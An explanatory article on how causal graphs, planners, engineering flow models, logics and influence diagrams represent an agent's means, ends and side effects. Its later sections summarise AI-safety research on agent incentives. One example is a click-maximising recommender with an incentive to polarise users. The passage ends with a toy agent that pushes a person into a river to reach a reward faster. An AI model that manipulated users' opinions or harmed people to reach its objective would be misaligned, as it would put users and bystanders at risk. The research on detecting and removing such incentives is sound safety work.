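# Representing means and ends in graphical models of agents

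## What must a diagram show to say that one thing is done for the sake of another?

A causal graph shows variables joined by arrows, each of which stands for direct causal influence. Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers use these graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed one part of a system. Some of these systems contain agents: people, animals or machines that act for a purpose. When a person lights a fire for heat, the fire also gives light. A causal graph can show that the fire causes both, but it has no obvious way to show that the person lit it only for the heat. Several groups of researchers have tried to extend or replace causal graphs in order to represent such purposes.

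### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A gas grill, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), is enough to show the parts. A knob sets the flow of gas from 0 (off) to 3 (high), provided the gas is connected. The flame burns at the level of the gas if someone presses the igniter, and meat on the grill cooks to the level of the flame, from 1 (rare) to 3 (well done). Three equations describe this:

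- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Each equation has an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. The graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so arrows run from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame to the cooked meat. The graph holds less information than the equations because it shows that the flame depends on the gas, but not how. A cycle is a path of arrows from a variable back to itself. The grill's graph has no cycles, and most of the theory assumes graphs without them.

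Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation and leaving all the others unchanged. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame and the meat both have the value 3. If someone forces the flame to low regardless of the gas level, the equation Flame = 1 replaces the old one, the arrows into the flame disappear, and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because an intervention affects other variables only forward along the arrows. This intervention is usually written do(Flame = 1). An intervention can also give the variable a new rule instead of a fixed value. In this theory, an intervention is any causal process that acts on the system from outside, with "no essential connection with human action", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it.

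A structural causal model adds chance. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which the model has four parts: the variables of interest, a background variable for each of them that covers whatever the model leaves out, an equation for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution for each background variable. If the grill's spark catches only nine times in ten, then Flame = Gas level × Igniter × U, where the background variable U is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

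Such a model also gives counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Calculating one means inferring the background variables from what did happen, then intervening on the model while holding them fixed. For example, a cook who sees the flame burning at 3 can infer that the spark caught (U = 1), so the flame would certainly have burned low if the knob had been at 1. If the cook plans to set the knob to 1 tomorrow, there is no flame yet from which to infer U, and the cook should expect one with probability 0.9. Researchers often draw the actual and counterfactual cases side by side as a twin graph, with a copy of the variables for each case and the same background variables feeding both.

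### Two senses of "why"

If someone asks why the meat is well done, we can answer from the equations that the flame was high. If someone asks why the cook turned the knob, the relevant answer is that the cook wanted dinner. An account of nerves and muscles would be true but beside the point. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John borrow names for these two questions from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "How come?" asks for the process that led to something, and "What for?" asks for its purpose.

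Aristotle counted ends among the answers to the question "why?", alongside the causes that set things in motion. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe revived the distinction in *Intention* (1957), where she defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, uses an example to show how much the vocabulary changes between asking about causes and asking about ends. A boulder that rolls past a tree misses it but does not fail to hit it, since failing requires an aim.

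Philosophers disagree about whether explaining what an action is for is a kind of causal explanation. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that people's reasons cause their actions, and Anscombe held that they do not. On either view, a graph of an action and its effects may not show what the action is for. Even if a purpose consists entirely of causal facts, the graph may omit those facts.

### The smoking puzzle

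Smoking gives pleasure and damages the lungs. With S for smoking, P for pleasure and D for lung damage, the causal graph has two arrows, S → P and S → D. Compagno uses this case to show what the graph leaves out, assuming for simplicity that smoking always produces both effects.

An ordinary smoker smokes for the pleasure and puts up with the damage, while a perverse smoker smokes to damage the lungs and doesn't care about the pleasure. The same graph and the same equations, P = S and D = S, describe both smokers. Their data are also the same, since on every occasion either both effects occur or neither does. For each smoker, there would have been neither pleasure nor damage without smoking. Knowledge doesn't distinguish them either, because the ordinary smoker may be fully aware of the damage. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) calls this the "fundamental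 problem" of inferring purposes. The effects of an action occur together, so even a complete and correct causal graph doesn't show which of them the agent was after.

The two smokers would respond differently if cigarettes changed. Compagno observes that the ordinary smoker would quit if cigarettes no longer gave pleasure, but would carry on if they no longer harmed the lungs. These counterfactuals run from effect to cause, and the standard model gets some of them wrong. Taking the pleasure out of cigarettes is an intervention on P. No arrow leaves P, so the model predicts that smoking will go on as before, which is wrong for the ordinary smoker. It makes the same prediction about removing the damage, which is wrong for the perverse smoker. Under suitable assumptions, an experiment can exploit this difference between the two smokers. The graph is therefore missing a real dependence with observable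 consequences, not just a comment on the smoker's state of mind.

### Means, ends and side effects

An end is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake. A means is an outcome or action that the agent pursues because it helps bring about an end. A side effect is an effect that is not part of the agent's reason for acting, even if the agent foresaw it. For the ordinary smoker, pleasure is the end, smoking is the means and lung damage is a side effect.

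Moral philosophers have relied on these distinctions for centuries, especially in the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who wrote in discussing self-defence that one act may have two effects, only one of them intended. The standard modern illustration compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians as a means of weakening the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees, with equal certainty, that the same number of civilians will die as a side effect. Philosophers dispute whether this difference matters morally, but one can accept the distinction between means and side effects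 without accepting the doctrine.

A means has to lie on a path of arrows from the action to the end, or the agent has to believe that it does. Lung damage does not lie between smoking and pleasure, so a smoker who knows the graph cannot be using lung damage as a means to pleasure. But lying on such a path is not enough, as the bombers show. Civilian deaths may weaken the enemy's resolve whichever pilot causes them. In that case, the tactical bomber's graph also contains the path from raid to deaths to resolve, even though the tactical bomber did not fly the mission to weaken the enemy's resolve.

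### Why not draw an arrow from the goal to the action?

Suppose we add an arrow from P back to S to show that the smoker smokes for pleasure. If we read it like the other arrows, it would have a later event influence an earlier one, because the pleasure comes after the smoker lights up. Causal influence runs forward in time.

The arrow also closes a cycle, and equations in a cycle may not have exactly one solution. With P = S and S = P, smoking with pleasure and abstaining without it are both solutions, and the model gives no way to choose between them. Other cycles have no solution, even when they describe something as ordinary as heating a room. In an example from Compagno and Zennaro, a room is warm if the weather is warm or the heater is on, and someone turns the heater on when the room is cold. If both rules go into one set of equations, the equations have no solution on a cold day.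 If the heater is on, the room is warm, so the heater must be off. If it is off, the room is cold, so it must be on.

Putting dates on the variables often removes a cycle. The price of a phone affects demand and demand affects the price, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* explains that a price cut at noon on Monday raises demand that afternoon, which may push up the price later, so nothing runs backward in time. Similarly, one could draw an arrow from yesterday's pleasure to today's cigarette, and for many smokers that arrow is probably correct. But it is an answer to "how come?", and it does not fit someone who smokes a first cigarette for the pleasure it is supposed to give, because there is no earlier pleasure for the arrow to start from. Compagno and Zennaro object on more practical grounds that dated variables require observations of the system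 at several times, which researchers often lack.

A diagram can also represent the purpose as a desire that precedes the action. An arrow from "wants pleasure" to S runs forward in time and makes no cycle, and it is what Davidson's view would suggest. Compagno rejects this as well, calling such mental causes "inherently contradictory" because they would have to depend on the effects they help to produce. That seems too strong, since a desire depends on what the smoker expects, and the smoker has that expectation before smoking. A better objection is that nothing in the graph connects the node "wants pleasure" with the node P. If the node were renamed "wants lung damage", every arrow and equation would stay the same. Only the label expresses the purpose, and the reader has to infer its link to P. Influence diagrams show this link by marking a variable such as P as something the agent values.

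### Four tests

Compagno and Zennaro list seven requirements for a model of intention. For instance, a model should contain no cycles, work with undated data and help separate an action's intended effects from its other effects. These requirements suit their purpose, but they do not include distinguishing means from ends. Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the agent knows the true causal graph, which excludes agents who are mistaken about what their actions do. Four more general tests apply to diagrams of purposes in any notation.

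1. Does it separate a means from a side effect? The terror bomber and the tactical bomber should get different diagrams, even in a war where civilian deaths weaken the enemy's resolve in both cases. The answer may depend on how finely the modeller divides up events. Critics of double effect have long complained that some harms lie so close to the agent's means that it is hard to call them mere side effects, and a graph inherits the difficulty as a choice about which variables get a node of their own.

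2. Does it separate a means from an end? Compagno describes a graph in which sport leads to weight loss, weight loss to fitness, and fitness to a longer life, while sport also leads directly to medals. One person trains to be fit and is pleased to hear about the longer life. Another trains to live longer and cares about fitness only as the way there. Both intend to become fit. A diagram that simply marks fitness as intended passes over the difference, which would matter a good deal if fitness turned out not to lengthen life: only the person after a longer life would lose the reason to train.

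3. Does it allow for a purpose that fails? A heart is supposed to pump blood even when it is failing to, as Steve remarks in the dialogue with Ramana and John, and people do not always carry out their intentions. A model with background variables copes easily when the usual connection breaks down on one occasion, as when the grill's spark does not catch. It is harder when there was never a connection. Compagno mentions someone who performs magical rites to stay healthy. Health is the end, yet no arrow runs from the rites to health, and Compagno concedes that on his approach the intention would leave no observable trace. To represent it, a diagram would need the graph that the agent believes in as well as the true one.

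4. Can data or experiments check its claims, or does the modeller put them in? It would be unfair to demand a diagram free of assumptions, since ordinary causal arrows rest on assumptions too; nobody observes causation directly. The fair demand is that, once the causal graph is granted, some possible observation would count against the claim about purpose. When the available evidence would settle the claim uniquely, statisticians call it identifiable. A diagram can pass this test in one respect and not in another. Compagno's own diagrams tag one variable as the action and some of its effects as wanted. He proposes ways to check the tags on the effects, but leaves it to the researcher to decide that the event was an action in the first place, and he grants that one could use the same tags to describe a warm room as the intended effect of a thermostat.

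## What do diagrams look like whose arrows mean "in order to"?

One way to represent purposes is to give them their own arrows. Programmers, engineers, decision analysts and logicians have each devised a notation that connects a step to its purpose. Making tea is a simple example for comparing these notations. A cook fills a kettle, boils the water, puts tea leaves in a pot and pours the water over them. Boiling the water also makes steam, which the cook expects but has no use for.

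### Planning: links from one step to a later one

A planning program takes a goal, a description of the starting situation and a list of possible actions, and works out which actions will reach the goal. The programmer describes each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | None | Water in kettle |
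| Boil | Water in kettle | Water boiling, steam |
| Add leaves | Leaves in tin | Leaves in pot |
| Pour | Water boiling, leaves in pot | Tea in pot |

A causal link joins two actions and carries the condition that the first supplies to the second. For example, the link from Boil to Pour carries "water boiling". Austin Tate invented these links in 1977 for a planner called NONLIN. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* (Younes, 2003; POCL stands for "partial-order causal-link") calls a link "a commitment by the planner" to meet the later action's precondition through the earlier action's effect. A link therefore represents more than cause and effect. Boil also causes steam, but no link carries the steam because no later step needs it.

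The planner works backward from the goal. It begins with two dummy actions: Start, whose effects describe the starting situation, and Finish, whose preconditions are the goals. For the tea, it could continue like this:

1. Finish needs tea in the pot, and nothing supplies it yet. The planner adds Pour and links it to Finish.
2. Pour needs boiling water and leaves in the pot. The planner adds Boil and Add leaves, and links both to Pour.
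3. Boil needs water in the kettle, so the planner adds Fill. Add leaves needs leaves in the tin, which Start supplies.
4. Every precondition now has a link, and the plan is complete.

The cook can add the leaves before or after boiling the water, so the planner leaves the order open until something forces a choice. Suppose the cook also wants to rinse the pot, which washes out whatever is in it. A rinse between Add leaves and Pour would break the link that carries "leaves in pot", and a rinse after Pour would wash out the tea. The planner finds both conflicts by checking the links, and puts the rinse before Add leaves. McAllester and Rosenblatt's *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* turned Tate's procedure into a simple algorithm that is sound and complete, which means it returns only plans that work and can find one whenever one exists.

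Someone else might boil the same kettle to steam open a letter. The action and its effects are the same as the cook's, but this plan has a link for the steam from Boil to a later action, Open letter, and no link for the boiling water. Causal links therefore distinguish a means from a side effect, which the causal graph of smoking could not do. They also distinguish a means from an end. If the cook wants tea for its own sake, a link runs from Pour straight to Finish. If the cook wants tea only to stay awake, the link from Pour runs to another action, Drink, and the condition linked to Finish is "awake".

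The notation can also represent plans that go wrong. If the tin is empty, Add leaves has a precondition with no link, which shows what is missing. If the kettle breaks, the link from Boil to Pour still records what the boiling was for, and the planner can search for another action that supplies boiling water, such as heating a pan on the hob. Mistaken beliefs are harder to represent. The simplest planners are designed on the assumption that the starting situation is known, the effects of every action are certain and nothing else changes the world. If the programmer lists health as an effect of magical rites, the planner will link the rites to health, and the plan will not show that this is a mistake.

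### Engineering: equipment, functions and objectives

Morten Lind, an engineer at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), invented multilevel flow modelling for industrial plants that process energy and materials. These models describe a plant at several levels by what its parts are for. Lind (1982), in *Multilevel Flow Modelling of Process Plant for Diagnosis and Control*, used a nuclear power plant as the example. DTU's *Modeling* gives the example of a pump on an oil platform. The pump converts energy in order to circulate water, and circulating water is one of the functions that make up the platform's production of oil and gas.

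A simplified model of the tea would have four levels:

- **Objective:** tea in the pot.
- **Flow of mass:** water moves from the kettle to the pot.
- **Flow of energy:** heat moves from the mains into the water.
- **Equipment:** the kettle with its heating element, and the pot.

Means-end relations join the levels. The heating element is a means of moving heat into the water, the heat makes the water suitable for brewing, and the flow of hot water into the pot achieves the objective. The model may also include steam, because the energy that enters the kettle must equal the energy that leaves it or stays there. But no means-end relation runs from the steam to the objective, so the steam is a side effect.

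Engineers use these models mainly to diagnose faults. If the tea is lukewarm, they can follow the relations from the objective down to the flow of heat and then to the heating element. In *Functional Modelling for Fault Diagnosis and Its Application for NPP* (nuclear power plants), Lind and Zhang (2014) argue that models for diagnosis need levels that reflect the plant's goals and functions. A list of parts and connections would show that the element is broken, but not why that matters or what could replace it.

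*Knowledge Acquisition and Strategies for Multilevel Flow Modelling* (Lind, 2017) describes the means-end relation in these models as both intentional and causal, since an item is a means to an end only if it can cause that end. We can check the causal side by using a thermometer to see whether the element heats the water. The intentional side is harder to check. Goals refer to physical quantities such as temperature, but Lind argues that nobody can derive them from the laws of nature and the structure of the plant. For example, the physics of boiling water would be the same if the goal were to sterilise bottles.

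The modeller has to learn the purposes from design documents, operating procedures and the people who know the plant. Lind observes that the documents often leave purposes implicit and that equipment suppliers may not share their design assumptions. Part names are also unreliable. Industry often names equipment after its usual function, as with "heat exchanger", but an operator may use it for something its designer never intended. Multilevel flow models therefore describe the equipment and its functions separately.

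Lind calls building the models slow and prone to error, whether the modeller starts from the equipment or from the goals, and proposes libraries of ready-made models for common pieces of plant. Larsson (2002), in *Diagnostic reasoning based on means-end models*, describes the task as easy relative to writing the equations of control theory or the rule bases of expert systems, so both assessments can be right. Lind doubts that software could ever do the whole job, partly because engineers solve the same design problem in so many ways.

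The decision analyst Ralph Keeney draws networks that contain only objectives. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), he recommends asking why each objective is important. The cook might want boiling water in order to have tea, and tea in order to stay awake. Each answer adds an arrow from a means to an end. The questions stop at an objective that matters for its own sake, which Keeney calls fundamental. Such a network contains no kettle and no sequence of steps. It helps people sort out what they want before they compare ways of getting it.

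### Logic: what makes an action a means?

Plant engineers and the programmers of planners assume that some actions are means to some ends. *A semantics for means-end relations* (Hughes, Kroes and Zwart, 2006) sets out to define when such a claim is true. It uses propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about programs. This logic has two kinds of expression, propositions and programs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Dynamic Logic*), and the paper uses actions in place of programs. Its diagrams show possible states of the world. For each action, arrows lead from a state to every state that might result.

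The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible outcome of the action α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one. Hughes and colleagues define three relations between an action α and an end φ in a given state. The two operators are enough to define both kinds of sufficient means, but the definition of necessary means also needs an account of when doing one action includes doing another:

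- **Weakly sufficient means:** doing α may bring about φ. In symbols, ⟨α⟩φ.
- **Sufficient means:** doing α is possible and is sure to bring about φ. In symbols, [α]φ ∧ ⟨α⟩⊤, where ⊤ is a proposition that is always true.
- **Necessary means:** there is some way to reach φ, and every way of reaching it includes doing α.

Suppose the kettle is full but sometimes trips the fuse. Switching it on is then a weakly sufficient means to boiling water, but not a sufficient one. If there is no other way to heat water, switching the kettle on is also a necessary means. When the kettle is empty, the sequence "fill, then switch on" is necessary, although the cook may do other things in between. A necessary means may still fail, since a cook who fills the kettle, empties it and then switches it on has carried out the whole sequence but has no boiling water. Adding a pan and a hob to the model makes the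 kettle unnecessary, because the model then has a path to boiling water that doesn't include the kettle.

The clause ⟨α⟩⊤ excludes impossible actions. If there is no kettle, switching it on has no outcomes, so every outcome trivially contains tea. Without the clause, an impossible action would count as a sufficient means to any end.

Hughes and colleagues reserve the word "means" for actions. Having boiling water is a condition, so they call it an intermediate end, which the cook adopts because pouring makes tea only if the water is hot. Reasoning through intermediate ends can go wrong. In their example, a suitor reasons that money might win a sweetheart's consent to marriage and that robbing the sweetheart would provide the money, and wrongly concludes that the robbery might win consent. To block such inferences, Hughes and colleagues use a conditional that further facts can overturn. "If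 ψ, then normally φ" is true when φ holds in all the normal states where ψ holds, and a state in which the suitor has just robbed the sweetheart is not a normal state of having money.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the definition of sufficient means. Any possible action is a sufficient means to something inevitable, so switching on the kettle counts as a means to making 1 + 1 equal 2. Requiring that some other action might fail to bring about the end is not enough to fix this. Suppose it is almost dawn, and compare flipping a light switch thirty times with flipping it once. The sun will be up after thirty flips but not after one, so thirty flips would still count as a means to daylight. They suspect that the two actions need to take about the same time, but leave the problem open. A causal graph with separate variables for flipping the switch and for the time of day avoids the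 problem, since intervening on the switch would not change when the sun rises.

A second limitation, which matters more when inferring purposes from a diagram, is that the end φ can be any condition, whether or not anybody wants it. Boiling the kettle is just as much a means to steam as to boiling water, even when the cook has no use for the steam. The definitions cover what an action could be good for, so they do not distinguish the cook's means from the side effects.

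This is partly deliberate, because Hughes and colleagues are analysing one premise of a practical syllogism. In their example, taken from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, someone wants to make a hut habitable, it will not become habitable unless they heat it, and so they must heat it. The want is a separate premise from the one they analyse. *Practical inference*, a later chapter that uses the same kind of logic, treats wanting something as imposing an obligation on oneself. The formal language can then express the want, but the modeller still has to supply it.

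### Better and worse means

In *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) ask how agents judge that one means is better than another, for example when a cook chooses between a kettle and a microwave. Their answer also starts from von Wright, for whom acting is interfering with the course of nature. An agent can produce a condition (boil water), destroy it (cool the water with ice), preserve it (keep the tea warm under a cosy) or suppress it (take milk off the hob before it boils over). Each type involves a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

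Their Temporal Logic of Actions and Expectations has a single past and a branching future. In it, van Berkel and colleagues define "instruments", their word for means, relative to an agent and a moment:

- An action is an **instrument** for φ if it has led to φ for the agent at least once and the agent expects it to do so next time.
- An instrument is **excellent** if it has always led to φ in the agent's past.
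- One instrument is **better** than another if it has been more successful for the agent in the past.

They measure success as the number of achievements divided by the total number of achievements and failures. A failure occurs when the agent expected the action to bring about φ and it did not. If the kettle has nine achievements and one failure, its ratio is 0.9. A microwave that the cook has used once, successfully, has a ratio of 1 and ranks higher. To avoid this, van Berkel and colleagues allow a minimum number of trials. If the minimum is five, the microwave is excluded and the kettle is the best instrument available.

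They base the ratio on past experience because the agent always has access to it. But under their formal definition, an outcome is an achievement only if, just before it occurred, the action guaranteed it whatever else might have happened. If the fuse could have blown on Tuesday but did not, boiling the water that day was not an achievement. The cook may remember Tuesday perfectly well without knowing whether the fuse could have blown.

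The definition also admits ends that were certain to come about anyway. If someone was certain to stay healthy, a magical rite "guaranteed" their health in this sense and can count as an excellent instrument. Van Berkel and colleagues notice the same problem with logical truths. They mention a stricter version, like those in other logics of action, which would also require that the end could have failed to come about.

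The formal system does not cover side effects. Von Wright called an instrument bad if it serves its purpose but has undesirable further effects. Van Berkel and colleagues give the example of ending a war with an atomic bomb, but they leave this notion undefined. Their logic can rank the kettle above the microwave for boiling water, but it cannot record that the cook is boiling the water for tea and not for steam.

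### What would count against an arrow?

A planning program stores the causal link and uses it to decide where the rinse may go, so a programmer can look up what each step is for. Nobody can look up a person's purposes this way. Lind relies on documents and experts, and Keeney on people's answers. These sources provide evidence about purposes, but they are outside the diagram and can be wrong.

Suppose a letter lies beside the kettle and comes unsealed in the steam. A correct plan diagram has a link from Boil to Finish carrying "letter unsealed" if the cook wanted this to happen, and no such link otherwise. The actions and their effects are the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell which diagram is right by watching the cook make tea. This is the same problem as the smoking puzzle, but plan diagrams can represent both answers.

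An experiment could help if we also assume that the cook avoids unnecessary steps. If someone handed the cook a flask of boiling water, a cook who wanted only tea would leave the kettle off, while one who also wanted the letter open would still boil it. The result would count against one of the two diagrams. But the assumption about how the cook chooses is not part of the meaning of a causal link.

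## What does a causal diagram gain when the goal is drawn as a node?

A plan diagram can record that a cook boils water for tea, but it contains no rule for how the cook chooses. An influence diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions and for what the agent values, and it adds a rule, usually that the agent chooses whatever brings the most value on average. The goal is then a node with ordinary arrows running into it. Planning as inference also gives the goal a node, but it treats success as already observed and works out which actions would make it likely.

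### Influence diagrams

Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute first used influence diagrams in 1973, according to *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011). They were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to help the US Defense Intelligence Agency decide whether to spend more on intelligence. Until then, analysts had drawn decision trees, which need a branch for every combination of choices and chance events. Howard and Matheson, whose earlier paper had introduced the method to most readers, recall in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) that a single diagram replaced "awkward manipulations" of these trees.

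In a standard example, an oil prospector must decide whether to drill at a site, and can first pay for a seismic test. The diagram has three kinds of node:

- **Decision nodes**, drawn as rectangles: whether to test and whether to drill.
- **Chance nodes**, drawn as ovals: how much oil there is, and what the test reveals.
- **Utility nodes**, drawn as diamonds: the cost of the test, and the profit or loss from drilling.

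An arrow into a chance node shows what its probabilities depend on, and an arrow into a utility node shows what the value depends on. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when choosing. The prospector sees the test result before drilling, so a link runs from the result to the drilling decision. No link runs from the oil to that decision, because the prospector can't observe the oil before drilling.

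A policy is a rule that turns this information into a choice, such as "drill if the test looks promising". An optimal policy has the highest expected utility, which is the total of the utility nodes averaged over everything that might happen.

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended the method to several agents, each with their own decision and utility nodes. In their example, Alice is considering building a patio, which would be worth more with a view of the ocean. A tree in Bob's garden blocks the view, and Alice could poison it. Bob can see whether the tree looks sick and can pay for a tree doctor. The diagram has a path from the poisoning through the tree's death to Alice's utility. The tree's death also lowers Bob's utility. If the diagram had only one kind of arrow and did not show which agent each utility node belongs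 to, it would not show whose purpose the tree's death serves.

Koller and Milch also point out that a policy has the same mathematical form as a chance node's probability table. Once every agent has a policy, the decision nodes become chance nodes and the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, a graph with a probability table for each variable given its parents. Someone who had only this network could calculate how often Alice poisons trees but could not tell that she wanted a view.

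The arrows in an influence diagram need not be causal, since a chance node may only be correlated with its parents. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) require the arrows to be causal and call the result a causal influence diagram. They then give every node a background variable and every node except the decision an equation, as in a structural causal model. Choosing a policy supplies the missing equation and makes the model an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as usual.

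### The smoking puzzle with a utility node

The ordinary smoker and the perverse smoker have the same causal graph, with arrows from smoking (S) to pleasure (P) and to lung damage (D). Their influence diagrams differ. For the ordinary smoker, an arrow runs from P to the utility node, and for the perverse smoker it runs from D. Cigarettes also cost money, so both diagrams need an arrow from S to utility.

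Suppose that each smoker values the desired effect at 5 and the money at 1, and that smoking always causes both pleasure and harm. The ordinary smoker's utility is 5P − S, which is 4 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, so the optimal policy is to smoke. If a manufacturer removes the pleasure from cigarettes, the utility of smoking falls to −1 and the optimal policy is to quit. If the manufacturer removes the harm instead, the utility stays at 4 and the smoker continues. The perverse smoker, whose utility is 5D − S, continues if the pleasure is removed and quits if the harm is removed.

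The plain causal graph got these responses wrong. The influence diagram gets them right without an arrow from pleasure back to smoking, because we solve for the best policy again after the change. This assumes that the smoker knows about the change. If the manufacturer alters the cigarettes secretly, the smoker keeps the old policy and lights up as before, at least the first time. The diagram does not show that the policy depends on how cigarettes work, so researchers later added mechanism variables to show this.

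The utility node also shows which variables are ends and which are means. If one person trains to be fit and another trains to live longer, training is a means for both, but the arrow into utility starts at fitness in the first person's diagram and at length of life in the second's.

How a diagram treats a mistaken belief depends on whether it represents the agent's beliefs or the real environment. Bielza and colleagues explain that in decision analysis, the probabilities represent the decision-maker's beliefs. An analyst could therefore draw an arrow from magical rites to health for someone who believes the rites work. Everitt and colleagues intend their arrows to reflect how the environment really works, so their diagram would have no such arrow. It would show that the rites are useless to someone who wants health, but not that the person performs them for the sake of health.

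### Which variables could be means?

Researchers have used causal influence diagrams to ask which variables an agent has a reason to control. Under an early definition, there is an incentive on a variable if the agent would gain from being able to set it at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this definition includes outcomes the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if no move could make that happen.

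They illustrate a narrower definition with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has a reason to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, so the lecturer would like to control it too, but the decision has no influence on illness.

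Everitt and colleagues call the narrower notion an instrumental control incentive. Write A for the agent's decision, X for the variable in question, U for total utility and o for what the agent observes. Let Xₐ be the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen some alternative a. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in situation o if, for every optimal policy,

E(U with X set to Xₐ | o) ≠ E(U | o)

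The right-hand side is the expected utility when the agent follows the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected utility when the agent makes the same decision and everything else responds to it, but X behaves as if the agent had chosen a. Comparing the two isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X.

Calculating both sides takes the equations and probabilities of the full model. But the graph alone can show whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

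A → … → X → … → U

If no path leads from A to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing X with Xₐ changes nothing. If no path leads from X to U, changing X cannot change utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, which proves one half of the result. For the other half, Everitt and colleagues show that any graph with a path from A through X to U can be given equations and probabilities that make the two sides differ.

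### Posts, opinions and clicks

Their main example is an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and aims for as many clicks as possible. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests, but not to make the user click more predictably by showing polarising content. The algorithm has a model of the user's original opinions, and an information link runs from this model to the choice of posts. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect clicks by influencing the user's opinions:

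- Posts → clicks
- Posts → influenced opinions → clicks

Clicks are the utility node. The influenced opinions lie on a path from the decision to utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on them. It admits none on the original opinions, because the posts come too late to change them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the incentive might arise in practice because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the algorithm could gain clicks by stirring up emotions.

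A diagram can admit an incentive that the algorithm does not have, depending on the probabilities. Suppose the algorithm chooses between a political post, which polarises the user, and an apolitical post, which does not. Users click the apolitical post with probability 0.4, and polarised users click the political post with probability 0.6, so the algorithm chooses the political post. Whether it has an incentive to polarise depends on the probability that a user would click the political post without having been polarised by it.

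| Effect of polarisation on clicks | Clicks on the political post without polarisation | Instrumental control incentive on opinions? | Would the algorithm still choose the political post if it did not polarise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Small gain | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| None | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Loss | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

The same graph fits all four rows, so the path can exist even when there is no incentive. Where polarisation has no effect on clicks on political posts, the arrow from opinions to clicks can still be correct, because polarised users might click less on apolitical posts.

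Even a genuine incentive does not show that polarisation is a means. If polarisation brings a large gain, the algorithm chooses the political post because it polarises, and polarisation is a means in the usual sense. But if polarisation causes a loss, the algorithm chooses the post despite the polarisation, which is an unwelcome side effect. There is an incentive in both cases, because the formula requires only that the two expected utilities differ, in either direction. For the same reason, a smoker who dislikes lung damage but smokes anyway has an instrumental control incentive on lung damage.

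The path criterion also fails to distinguish the two bombers. If the utility node represents victory and killing civilians would bring victory closer, the diagram has a path through civilian deaths to that node for both bombers.

A missing path is much more informative. If civilian deaths did not affect anything the pilot valued, an optimal pilot who knew this could not be using them as a means. This conclusion requires the right graph, because one overlooked arrow could complete a path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known, and that the graph cannot show how strong an incentive is. They also mention an earlier definition of intention that includes only the variables on which the agent's choice depends, but consider it not formal enough.

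The recommender's designers can remove the path by changing the objective. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The influenced opinions then have no arrow to utility, so the algorithm gains no utility by changing them. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. If its training data include users whose opinions had already been changed by earlier posts, the predictions may reflect those changes. Later work with mechanism variables raised a further objection to this analysis.

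### Training an agent to ignore a path

The redesigned recommender is an example of a more general method. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from parts of the world they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what state they should be in and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should reward, but they may still want the recommender to have no incentive to change people's beliefs.

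An ordinary objective gives an agent credit for all the effects of an action on its reward. A path-specific objective leaves out the effects that pass through the delicate variables. To score an action, the designers calculate the reward it would bring if those variables developed as they would have under some default action. They can estimate this by simulating a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how the variables normally change, or holding the variables at their current values. Under the new objective, the graph has no path from the decision to the delicate variables, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. This uses the path criterion to infer the absence of an incentive from the absence of a path, which is the direction in which the criterion is reliable.

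Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short route. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route.

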